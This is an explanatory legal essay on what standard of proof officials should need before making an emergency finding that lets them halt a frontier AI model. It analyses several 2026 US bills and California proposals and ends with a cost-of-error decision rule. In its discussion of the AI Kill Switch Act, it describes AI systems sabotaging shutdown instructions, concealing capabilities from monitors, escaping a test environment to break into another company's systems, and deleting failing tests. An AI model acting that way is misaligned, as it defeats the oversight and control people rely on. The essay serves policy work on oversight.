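# Evidentiary standards for a legal finding that an AI emergency exists

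## What an emergency finding is, and how the law measures proof

An emergency finding is an official's determination that the facts justifying emergency powers exist. A statute requires this finding before the official may use those powers. For artificial intelligence (AI), the main power is the halt order, a government order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of an AI model. Several 2026 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, would make emergency powers depend on such a finding.

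Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, use "emergency" for roughly two outcomes. In one, an AI system gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction. In the other, a system evades its creators' control and acquires resources to copy itself and gain power. They expect a catastrophe of either sort to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they call such risks novel and unprecedented. An official must therefore decide whether to stop a system before anyone can be certain that it is dangerous, with no past catastrophe of the kind to judge by. The harm may occur while she waits for certainty, but if she acts on a false alarm, she shuts down a lawful and perhaps valuable product.

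The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. U.S. bills often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. Much of the evidence about these models comes from capability evaluations, structured tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, so a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or only that the testers did not try hard enough.

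### Four separate questions

A legislature that creates a halt power has to settle four matters, and it is easy to confuse them.

The danger threshold is how likely, how large and how near the harm must be before the law allows a halt. CSIS found that existing state bills on frontier models all define catastrophic risk by high casualty or economic thresholds, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures set how large the harm must be, but not how likely or how near.

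The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the facts meet the danger threshold.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then said that the administration was studying an order under which future models with significant security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Under a rule like that, inconclusive tests keep a model off the market. Where the government must prove danger, the same tests leave the model running. (The order that emerged in June set up only a voluntary scheme.)

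The standard of review is how closely a court examines a finding someone else has made. A judge may have to uphold a finding she would not have made herself. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, for instance, she assesses the quality of the official's reasoning.

A court can change the standard of proof without shifting the burden to the other side, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the law required the employer to prove that they were exempt. The trial court demanded clear and convincing evidence of the exemption, and the company lost. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the employer had to show only that the exemption was more likely than not to apply, and sent the case back.

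The danger threshold and the standard of proof are harder to keep apart, because both can be expressed as percentages. The threshold is how likely a catastrophe must be, and the standard of proof is how sure officials must be of that likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law allows a halt when there is clear and convincing evidence that a model has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Officials have studied Model A thoroughly and are 80% sure that it has a 2% chance. They barely understand Model B. One disputed analysis puts its chance at 60%, but they think that analysis is only 30% likely to be right.

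The officials may halt Model A but not Model B, even though Model A is the safer of the two if each model is harmless whenever the analysis of its risk is wrong. On that assumption, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1.6% for Model A (0.8 × 0.02) and 18% for Model B (0.3 × 0.6). A legislature that wants officials to be able to halt Model B could lower the standard of proof, or it could define the danger threshold as the overall chance of catastrophe given everything officials know, including their doubts about the analysis. If it instead raised the danger threshold to a 50% chance of catastrophe, no evidence of a 2% risk, however strong, would justify halting Model A. A demanding standard of proof can therefore be easier to meet than a lax one if it applies to a lower danger threshold.

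### The ladder of standards

American law has a series of named standards of proof, each requiring a different degree of certainty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the government needs less proof for actions that intrude less on liberty.

Reasonable suspicion is one of the lowest standards. It lets a police officer stop someone briefly or pat down their outer clothing. The officer must be able to point to specific facts and the inferences drawn from them, so a hunch is not enough. One officer stopped two airport travellers because they carried similar bags, stood apart in line and glanced at each other. He found cocaine, but the Supreme Court still held that the stop was unjustified.

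Probable cause, the standard for arrests and search warrants, requires a "fair probability" of criminal activity. Of the traditional standards, it is the closest to a reasonable belief, and the Supreme Court has described its substance as "a reasonable ground for belief of guilt". The probability can be below 50%. When an officer found cocaine in a car with three occupants and nothing pointed to any one of them in particular, the Court allowed him to arrest all three.

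Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. Courts mainly use this standard to review an agency's factual findings, so it mostly sets the minimum evidence a finding needs to survive review. Two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same record, and substantial evidence could support both.

Preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, requires a party to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales* that this standard divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides.

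Clear and convincing evidence shows that a fact is highly probable. The government needs it to commit a person to a mental hospital against their will, to end a parent's rights over a child, or to take away someone's citizenship.

Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal conviction. Jurors must be firmly convinced of guilt, though not to a mathematical certainty.

These standards of proof developed for trials, which mostly decide what happened in the past. An emergency finding is largely about what an AI system may do next. Among the proceedings that use these standards, civil commitment is the closest comparison, because the state must show that a person is dangerous as well as mentally ill, and showing danger means predicting what the person may do.

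### What judges take the words to mean

Courts state these standards in words, but researchers have asked judges to translate them into percentages. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge for *Burdens of Proof* (1982) and received 195 completed copies. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers 124 judges gave to a similar survey at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. All but three of these judges were from state trial courts. The last column below gives the standard deviation for the later survey, which measures how far the answers typically lay from the average.

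| Standard | Average, McCauliff | Average, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | Standard deviation, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Substantial evidence | 49% | not asked | not asked |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
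| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

The averages rise in the expected order, and those for the three trial standards barely changed in three decades. Individual answers are much less consistent. McCauliff's judges put substantial evidence anywhere from 10% to 100%. Twenty-one of them thought that proof beyond a reasonable doubt meant 100% certainty, and one judge left reasonable suspicion blank because he had "never heard of this one". In an earlier poll of ten federal judges in New York, which McCauliff reprints, one judge set a variant of clear and convincing evidence at 90%, higher than the 85% the same judge gave for the criminal standard.

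Judges disagree most about the lowest standards of proof, which a legislature would most naturally choose for a provisional order (a short halt based on a preliminary determination). In the later survey, readings of reasonable suspicion as low as 20% and as high as 64% both fell within one standard deviation of the average. The same judges placed probable cause and preponderance less than five percentage points apart, although the law treats them as different standards.

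Differences between standards of proof can matter in an emergency. In August 2001, weeks before the 11 September attacks, the FBI's Minneapolis office wanted to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had refused consent. Coleen Rowley, the office's chief lawyer, put the likelihood of criminal activity above 50% and believed there was probable cause for a warrant. But the agents needed approval from federal prosecutors, who she thought wanted something closer to clear and convincing evidence.

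The surveys have limits. The 2016 survey used a convenience sample, and most of the judges McCauliff approached did not complete her questionnaire. Several judges objected to the exercise, telling her that they do not think in percentages or that the type of case matters more than the phrase. Judges' answers on a form may be a poor guide to how they decide real cases.

Even so, at least one court has used such numbers to help decide an appeal. In a District of Columbia robbery case, the only evidence against a juvenile was an eyewitness who put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeals court overturned the finding of guilt two to one, partly because judges in an older survey had placed the criminal standard higher than that. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

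A legislature could avoid some of this variation by writing a number into the statute. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a 1990 research review, found that when instructions gave the standard as a probability, alone or alongside the legal wording, jurors found for plaintiffs less often as the standard rose. Purely verbal definitions did not have that effect.

The objection to putting a number on proof is that proof may not be a matter of probability at all. Ross (2024), an introduction to the philosophy of legal proof, discusses this question through the "Proof Paradox". Bare statistics can make a defendant's liability more likely than not, but a verdict based on them alone seems wrong to most people. Evidence about AI risk will often be statistical, so the paradox has some relevance here. It matters less for the danger threshold, which already concerns a probability.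 A number is easier to defend there than as a measure of how convinced the official is.

### "Finds", "determines", "has reason to believe"

Many emergency statutes name none of the usual standards of proof. The legislature writes only that an official "finds", "determines" or "has reason to believe" that a danger exists. In American mines, for example, a federal inspector who "finds" an imminent danger must order the miners out, but the word does not specify how sure the inspector must be.

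These verbs still set different requirements. "Finds" and "determines" require the official to reach a conclusion, take responsibility for it and perhaps defend it. "Has reason to believe" requires less, since a person can have good grounds for a belief without having settled the matter. It resembles "reasonable cause to believe", which the Supreme Court treats as equivalent to probable cause, although McCauliff's judges put the phrase slightly lower than probable cause, at 41% on average. "Deems" leaves the most to the official's judgment.

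Where the statute's verb does not specify a standard of proof, background law may supply one. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found that a mutual fund manager committed fraud, and permanently barred him from associating with any investment adviser. He argued that such a severe sanction, based on largely circumstantial evidence of intent, required clear and convincing proof. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It read the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, as setting preponderance of the evidence as the standard for formal hearings unless another statute provides otherwise. Formal hearings are those that Congress requires an agency to decide on a record. The Act also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the order, which for a halt order would ordinarily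 be the government.

Under the statute in *Steadman*, the SEC had to prove the violations by a preponderance of the evidence. It could then bar the manager for whatever period "it in its discretion shall deem appropriate". A halt power could likewise require proof of the danger but leave the length and scope of the halt to discretion.

*Steadman* would cover only part of a typical emergency scheme. It could apply to a final order, the longer halt that follows a written finding and an opportunity for a hearing. A provisional order would usually come before any hearing, and the default does not apply at that stage. A statute's text does not always show whether the formal rules apply. One of the two provisions in *Steadman* lacked the phrase "on the record", but the Court held that the formal rules applied, partly because the courts could not otherwise have reviewed the order effectively.

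A developer might argue for a higher standard than preponderance of the evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed three situations that call for one: a statute requires it, the Constitution requires it, or the government seeks to take "unusual coercive action" against an individual. A company facing an indefinite halt of its main product would surely invoke the third. Its argument looks weak, because the Court's examples were people losing their citizenship and because the severity of the sanction did not help the fund manager in *Steadman*. Justice Powell argued in dissent that severity should have mattered, since many criminal penalties are far milder than a lifetime ban from one's profession and still require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The manager had made no constitutional claim, however, so the majority did not decide whether due process might require a higher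 standard.

A legislature can remove most of this doubt by naming the standard, provided it avoids the phrase "substantial evidence." The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Steadman* that the phrase has two meanings in the Administrative Procedure Act. For the agency deciding the case, it means a preponderance of the evidence, while for the court reviewing the decision, it means only what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. A bill that allows a halt on "substantial evidence" of danger could mean either unless it makes clear who applies the test.

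## What the AI bills of 2026 would require before a halt

Several proposals before Congress in 2026 would let the federal government suspend a dangerous AI model. None had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The most detailed emergency power is in section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

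### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The meaning of that phrase depends on two definitions at the front of the bill.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activity will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident, so thousands of unrelated small frauds would not count even if they cost $2 billion together. In that incident, the model must be doing one of the following:

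- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or a user.

An imminent catastrophic risk is a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending".

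These definitions set how large the harm must be, though the figure is still in dispute. They specify how likely it must be only through the words "foreseeable" and "material", which the bill does not define. Lawyers usually call something material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. A 1% chance of a thousand deaths might well qualify, and a one-in-a-billion chance probably would not. Two Secretaries could reasonably disagree about any probability in between.

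The definition also excludes dangers from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A test showing that a model correctly explains how to grow a pathogen would therefore not be enough. The Secretary would also need evidence of how far someone could get with only a library and a search engine. A developer could not defend itself by showing that a rival's model gives the same help, however, because the exclusion covers only sources other than general-purpose AI models.

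Section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits before halting it. Her finding concerns only the risk, but the section provides that she "may" issue an order, so she is free to consider the downsides of a halt. The bill does require the independent auditors who check the largest developers to assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

### An imminent risk of a distant harm

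The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" covers risks of catastrophes that may be years away, though most people would take the phrase to mean that a catastrophe is about to happen. The words "present or impending" describe the risk, and a risk can be present long before any harm. Suppose a developer keeps a powerful model on a poorly secured server, and analysts expect thieves to need two years to build a weapon with it. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act immediately because the risk already exists.

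The bill's notice rules give this reading some support. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" rules that out. The rules imply that some imminent risks leave time for a warning and a repair, so the harm can be days or weeks away, but they do not show that it can be years away.

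A developer would reply that the literal reading makes "imminent" nearly meaningless, since almost any risk that exists is present. Courts try to give every word in a statute effect, and sometimes let a term's ordinary meaning narrow its definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply a broad definition of "chemical weapon" to a woman who put irritants on her rival's doorknob, partly because nobody would normally call that a chemical weapon. The developer could add that the section's short time limits and heavy penalties (up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations) look designed for true emergencies.

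Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI developers, appears to read the bill narrowly. It welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government act earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the literal reading is right, the government could already act before then. Congress could remove the doubt by stating whether the harm itself must be near.

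### From preliminary determination to final order

Under the FRONTIER Act, every halt begins with a provisional order. The Secretary can issue one on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, before making the full finding and without any technical assessment. The bill does not specify how sure she must be to make that preliminary determination. The order must state its preliminary basis and describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk.

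The developer then has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the application to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after the order began, whichever comes first. The Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts.

To keep the model halted, she must issue a final order while the provisional order is still in force. The final order requires the full finding, with a written statement of its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts 90 days. She can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

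The bill requires the technical assessment only for the full finding, and only if the Secretary has published methods "bearing on the finding". She must then apply those methods to the developer's activity before she makes the finding, and attach the results. The methods might specify how to test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and how much elicitation the testers should attempt. Section 8 does not require her to publish any methods, and without them she could rely on whatever evidence she had. If she had published demanding methods, she would need to complete the tests within the 45 days of the provisional order. The bill thus gives the department a reason to publish few methods or choose quick ones, although good published methods would make its findings more credible.

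The assessment does not bind the Secretary either. She could find an imminent catastrophic risk even if the tests detected nothing, for instance because she had other information or distrusted the elicitation. She would then have to explain the finding in the written statement, and a court could hold a poor explanation against her. She must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

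### "Adequate evidence"

Section 8 addresses the amount of proof only for the hearing on a provisional order, where the Secretary has the burden of demonstrating that "adequate evidence supports the order". She must also give the developer all the information she relied on. The section does not define "adequate evidence", which is not one of the usual standards of proof. Elsewhere, the bill does use a usual standard, requiring anyone who sues a licensed auditor for wilful misconduct to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A court might infer that section 8 sets a different, and probably lower, standard.

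The phrase "adequate evidence" does have an established meaning in federal procurement. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, an agency can suspend a contractor from new contracts on adequate evidence of fraud or other serious misconduct. The regulation defines adequate evidence as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission has occurred. Officials are to consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether anything corroborates the important allegations, and what they can reasonably infer. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington likened the standard to the probable cause needed for an arrest and required more than uncorroborated suspicion or accusation.

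If courts carried that meaning over, the Secretary would need roughly probable cause, which the judges in the two surveys put at 45% to 50% on average. The analogy is natural because a contractor's suspension is also a temporary measure while the government investigates. But the analogy has two problems.

The procurement definition concerns something that has already happened, whereas a halt order concerns a risk. Adapted to section 8, the definition would presumably require a reasonable belief that the model presents a foreseeable and material risk. That standard could be very easy to meet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials see a 45% chance that a model has a 2% risk of causing a qualifying incident, and a 55% chance that it is harmless. If 45% is enough for a reasonable belief and 2% is enough for a material risk, they could halt the model even though the overall chance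 of an incident is only 0.9% (0.45 × 0.02). Congress may want that if the potential catastrophe is large enough, but it is hard to tell from the words "adequate evidence" alone.

The procurement rules also require more proof for a longer exclusion. To debar a contractor, usually for up to three years, an agency must establish disputed facts by a preponderance of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act sets no higher standard for a final order and provides no further hearing when the Secretary issues or renews one. A model could therefore stay off the market for a year or more after a single hearing on whether adequate evidence supported the provisional order. If the developer does not request that hearing within 10 days, the Secretary never has to prove that the evidence was adequate.

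A developer could argue that the *Steadman* default, a preponderance of the evidence, applies to the hearing, but it would have to show that Congress intended a formal hearing on the record. The government would answer that "adequate evidence" is a different standard set by statute, which the Administrative Procedure Act allows. Congress could settle the point with a short definition. It could follow the procurement model by requiring reasonable belief for the provisional order and a preponderance for the final one.

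### The bill's progress since July

Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the committee's bill and related ones could reach the House floor in December as a single package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

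By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without her co-author, Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

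None of these reported changes alters the finding or the "adequate evidence" standard, but they could give the Secretary more to base a finding on. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Any version of the bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

### A trigger that looks backwards

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, takes a very different approach. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". She would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four events outside structured testing would count:

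- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

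Only one of these requires any harm. The bill would not require the Secretary to predict a catastrophe, or even to find that the incident might happen again. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm".

This makes the finding easier to prove in one respect, because the question is whether something happened, as it is in most trials. The Secretary could look for evidence in company logs and subpoena documents and testimony, and developers would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The bill does not specify a standard of proof for when she "determines" that an incident has occurred, but a preponderance of the evidence would be easy to apply to most of these facts.

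Some of the facts are harder to establish. The Secretary may be able to tell from logs that a model switched off a monitor, but not whether it was hiding something or made a mistake during a task. To establish that a system concealed an "intention", the Secretary would first have to establish that it had one, and researchers disagree about what would count as evidence of that. The loss-of-control definition, by contrast, could be too easy to satisfy. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. The order has no expiry date, and the main protection against overreaction is the requirement that any ordered action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

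The exclusion for structured testing could also cause disputes. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could argue that such an event happened during a test and so falls outside the definition. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that a model is no longer in one after it breaks out. The government's argument seems stronger, but the bill should state explicitly whether the definition covers an event like this, the most prominent incident of the year.

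The two House bills would cover different cases. Suppose laboratory tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus, but nobody has yet misused the model. The Secretary of Commerce could probably halt the model under the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have no covered incident to act on. Now suppose a model in ordinary commercial use disables the monitoring of a small company's billing system. That could be a covered incident, but a finding of catastrophic risk would require further evidence about what else the model might do.

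The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to maintain milder measures, such as slowing a model down, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The emergency clause does not use that phrase. If it did, the Secretary could act before an incident, though "credible risk" would need a definition as much as "adequate evidence" does.

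### Proposals still without a bill

Under Anthropic's own proposal, the AEGIS Act, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and a federal judge in Washington would decide. Anthropic shared the draft privately with members of Congress, and the law firm Baker Botts summarised it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

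Under this draft, the judge would decide the facts instead of reviewing an official's finding. The standard of proof would therefore matter more than it does under the FRONTIER Act, where the court examines only whether the Secretary acted reasonably and lawfully. Baker Botts mentions no standard. If the draft names none, the default for a final ruling would probably be a preponderance of the evidence. Much of the evidence would come from outside evaluators, who would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours.

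Baker Botts says that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That is relevant to how often such a power might be needed, but it would not defeat an application under the draft, because the trigger is a risk of such harm, not the harm itself.

Anthropic's public position has since gone further. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, includes independent safety testing with government authority to block models deemed unsafe. If developers had to pass such tests before release, they would bear the burden of proof, which the AEGIS draft leaves with the government.

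The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and were still taking advice on the text. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). "Immediate danger" suggests more clearly than "imminent catastrophic risk" that the harm must be close, but "serious" sets no figure for deaths or damage. Both inferences are weak until the sponsors publish a bill, because they rest on the wording of a press release.

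California may legislate sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control, according to an account by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, relayed by UA.News in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

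American courts do not ordinarily use "compelling evidence" as a standard. It sounds close to clear and convincing evidence, which would make California's proposal the most demanding of the group. Officials would find it hard to meet, because the order would take effect at once and they would have had little time to investigate. However, the wording may be a journalist's paraphrase, and the legislature could choose other words.

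Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the power as one that applies when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. It is unclear whether refusal would be a legal condition. If it were, officials would need evidence of the refusal as well as of the danger, and a company could delay an order by promising to act. Either way, the recommendations would give officials better evidence. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings.

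The recommendations are not binding, but from 7 December legislators can introduce bills to carry them out. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar new state requirements on incident reporting and independent audits of AI developers. It does not list state shutdown orders among the barred measures, so California might keep its power to halt a model but lose the main sources of evidence to justify using it. Trahan's rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place.

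In the United Kingdom, an amendment would allow data centres that run AI models to be shut down. Because one data centre can serve many customers, officials would need to establish which model was running there as well as whether it was dangerous.

The two House bills define their triggers at length but lack a clear standard of proof. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an industry commentary, criticizes the new proposals for leaving their triggers undefined. That criticism is fair for California's recommendations and for what the SAFE AI sponsors have announced, but not for the House bills.

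| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | Standard of proof | Main evidence | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss | None for the preliminary determination; "adequate evidence" if the developer seeks a hearing | Any information; no technical assessment needed | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
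| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | The same | None named | Written factual basis, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods | As above |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred outside structured testing | None named | Developers' incident reports, subpoenaed documents and testimony | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
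| AEGIS Act | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None reported | Developers' tests and incident reports, outside evaluators' warnings | Private draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Awaits bill text | "Serious and immediate danger" | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Outline only |
| California recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | "Compelling evidence", as reported | Auditors' findings, incident reports within 48 hours | Not binding; bills possible from 7 December |

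### The suspension of June 2026

The federal government has already caused a halt without any of these laws. In June 2026, an export-control action led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Export controls limit what people may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. They do not formally ban a product at home, but they can have that effect if a company cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones or depends on foreign staff.

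The public explanation was less detailed than the written finding that section 8 would require. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu refers to White House "clampdowns" on OpenAI and Anthropic models "over possible security risks". A possible risk is a much lower threshold than a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths, and the phrase does not indicate what evidence officials had or how sure they were.

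Export law may not have required them to say. The usual authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its implementing regulations let the Commerce Department require a single company, by letter, to get a licence for particular exports, typically because the department sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach a prohibited user or serve a prohibited purpose. The department does not have to find that a catastrophe is likely or hold a hearing first, and the statute names no standard of proof for these decisions. The Act also exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on formal hearings and judicial review. If the June action rested on this authority, the *Steadman* default would not have applied.

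The FRONTIER Act would restrict this route. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that broke this rule. But the rule applies only if catastrophic risk is the whole or a substantial part of the government's reason. Officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military, could still use export controls and avoid the written finding.

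Even under section 8, the government might not have had to prove its case in June. If Anthropic had received a provisional order and applied for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have had until day 31 to decide. A suspension of nearly three weeks would have ended before then, so she could have lifted the order without showing that adequate evidence supported it.

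## How high the bar should be

Officials deciding on a halt order can mistakenly halt a model that would have done no harm, or leave one running that goes on to cause a catastrophe. A higher bar makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. One way to set the bar is to compare how bad each mistake would be. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, traces this approach to two papers on criminal trials from the late 1960s.

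### The cost-of-error rule

Let p be the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe unless the government halts it. Let H be the harm of that missed emergency and C the cost of a mistaken halt. If officials leave the model running, the expected loss (the probability of the loss times its size) is p × H. If they halt it, they lose C only if the model was harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. A halt is the better choice when

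p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + H).

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the same rule for trials, with H as the harm of acquitting a guilty person and C as the harm of convicting an innocent one. If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal, the rule requires 91% certainty, close to the 90% that judges give for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

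For AI, how high the bar should be depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. The table below assumes that a mistaken halt costs the developer and its customers a total of $10 billion, an invented figure.

| Harm of a missed emergency | Halt if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 91% |
| $10 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 1% |

The first row is the floor in several of the 2026 bills. Their other floor, 50 deaths, gives a similar result. U.S. agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, so 50 deaths come to about $650 million.

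Under the rule, the right standard of proof depends on how bad a mistaken halt is compared with a missed emergency. A preponderance of the evidence makes sense if the two are equally bad. Clear and convincing evidence, which judges put at about 75% probability, makes sense if a mistaken halt is three times as bad.

The probability in the rule already includes officials' doubts about their own evidence, so with $1 trillion at stake, the rule would halt both models in the earlier example, the well-studied Model A (1.6%) and the poorly understood Model B (18%). Jellema notes that some legal systems add a second standard for how confident the court must be in the probability. A second standard could prevent Model B from being halted, but the best reason to have one is that officials' rough guesses may be badly wrong.

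Economists sometimes state the bar as the strength of evidence needed. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, measures strength by how much more likely the evidence is if the act is harmful than if it is benign. Suppose one frontier model in a thousand is truly dangerous, and an alarming test result is ten times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. After that result, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1%, just enough to justify a halt if $1 trillion is at stake. With only $1 billion at stake, the result would have to be about 10,000 times as common among dangerous models. The ordinary civil standard is the same in both cases, and Kaplow criticises conventional burdens of proof for ignoring such consequences.

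### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a halt always prevents the catastrophe, but a halt may fail if thieves have already copied the model or a foreign rival soon releases one like it. If a halt works only half the time, it prevents half the expected harm, and the bar for a $1 trillion catastrophe rises from 1% to 2%. If it works one time in ten, the bar is 9%.

The formula also assumes that a justified halt costs nothing, but customers lose the service whether or not the model was dangerous. If a halt costs $10 billion in either case, it is worthwhile only when p exceeds C / H. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that threshold is still about 1%. For a $1 billion catastrophe, it is 1,000%, so the halt would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain.

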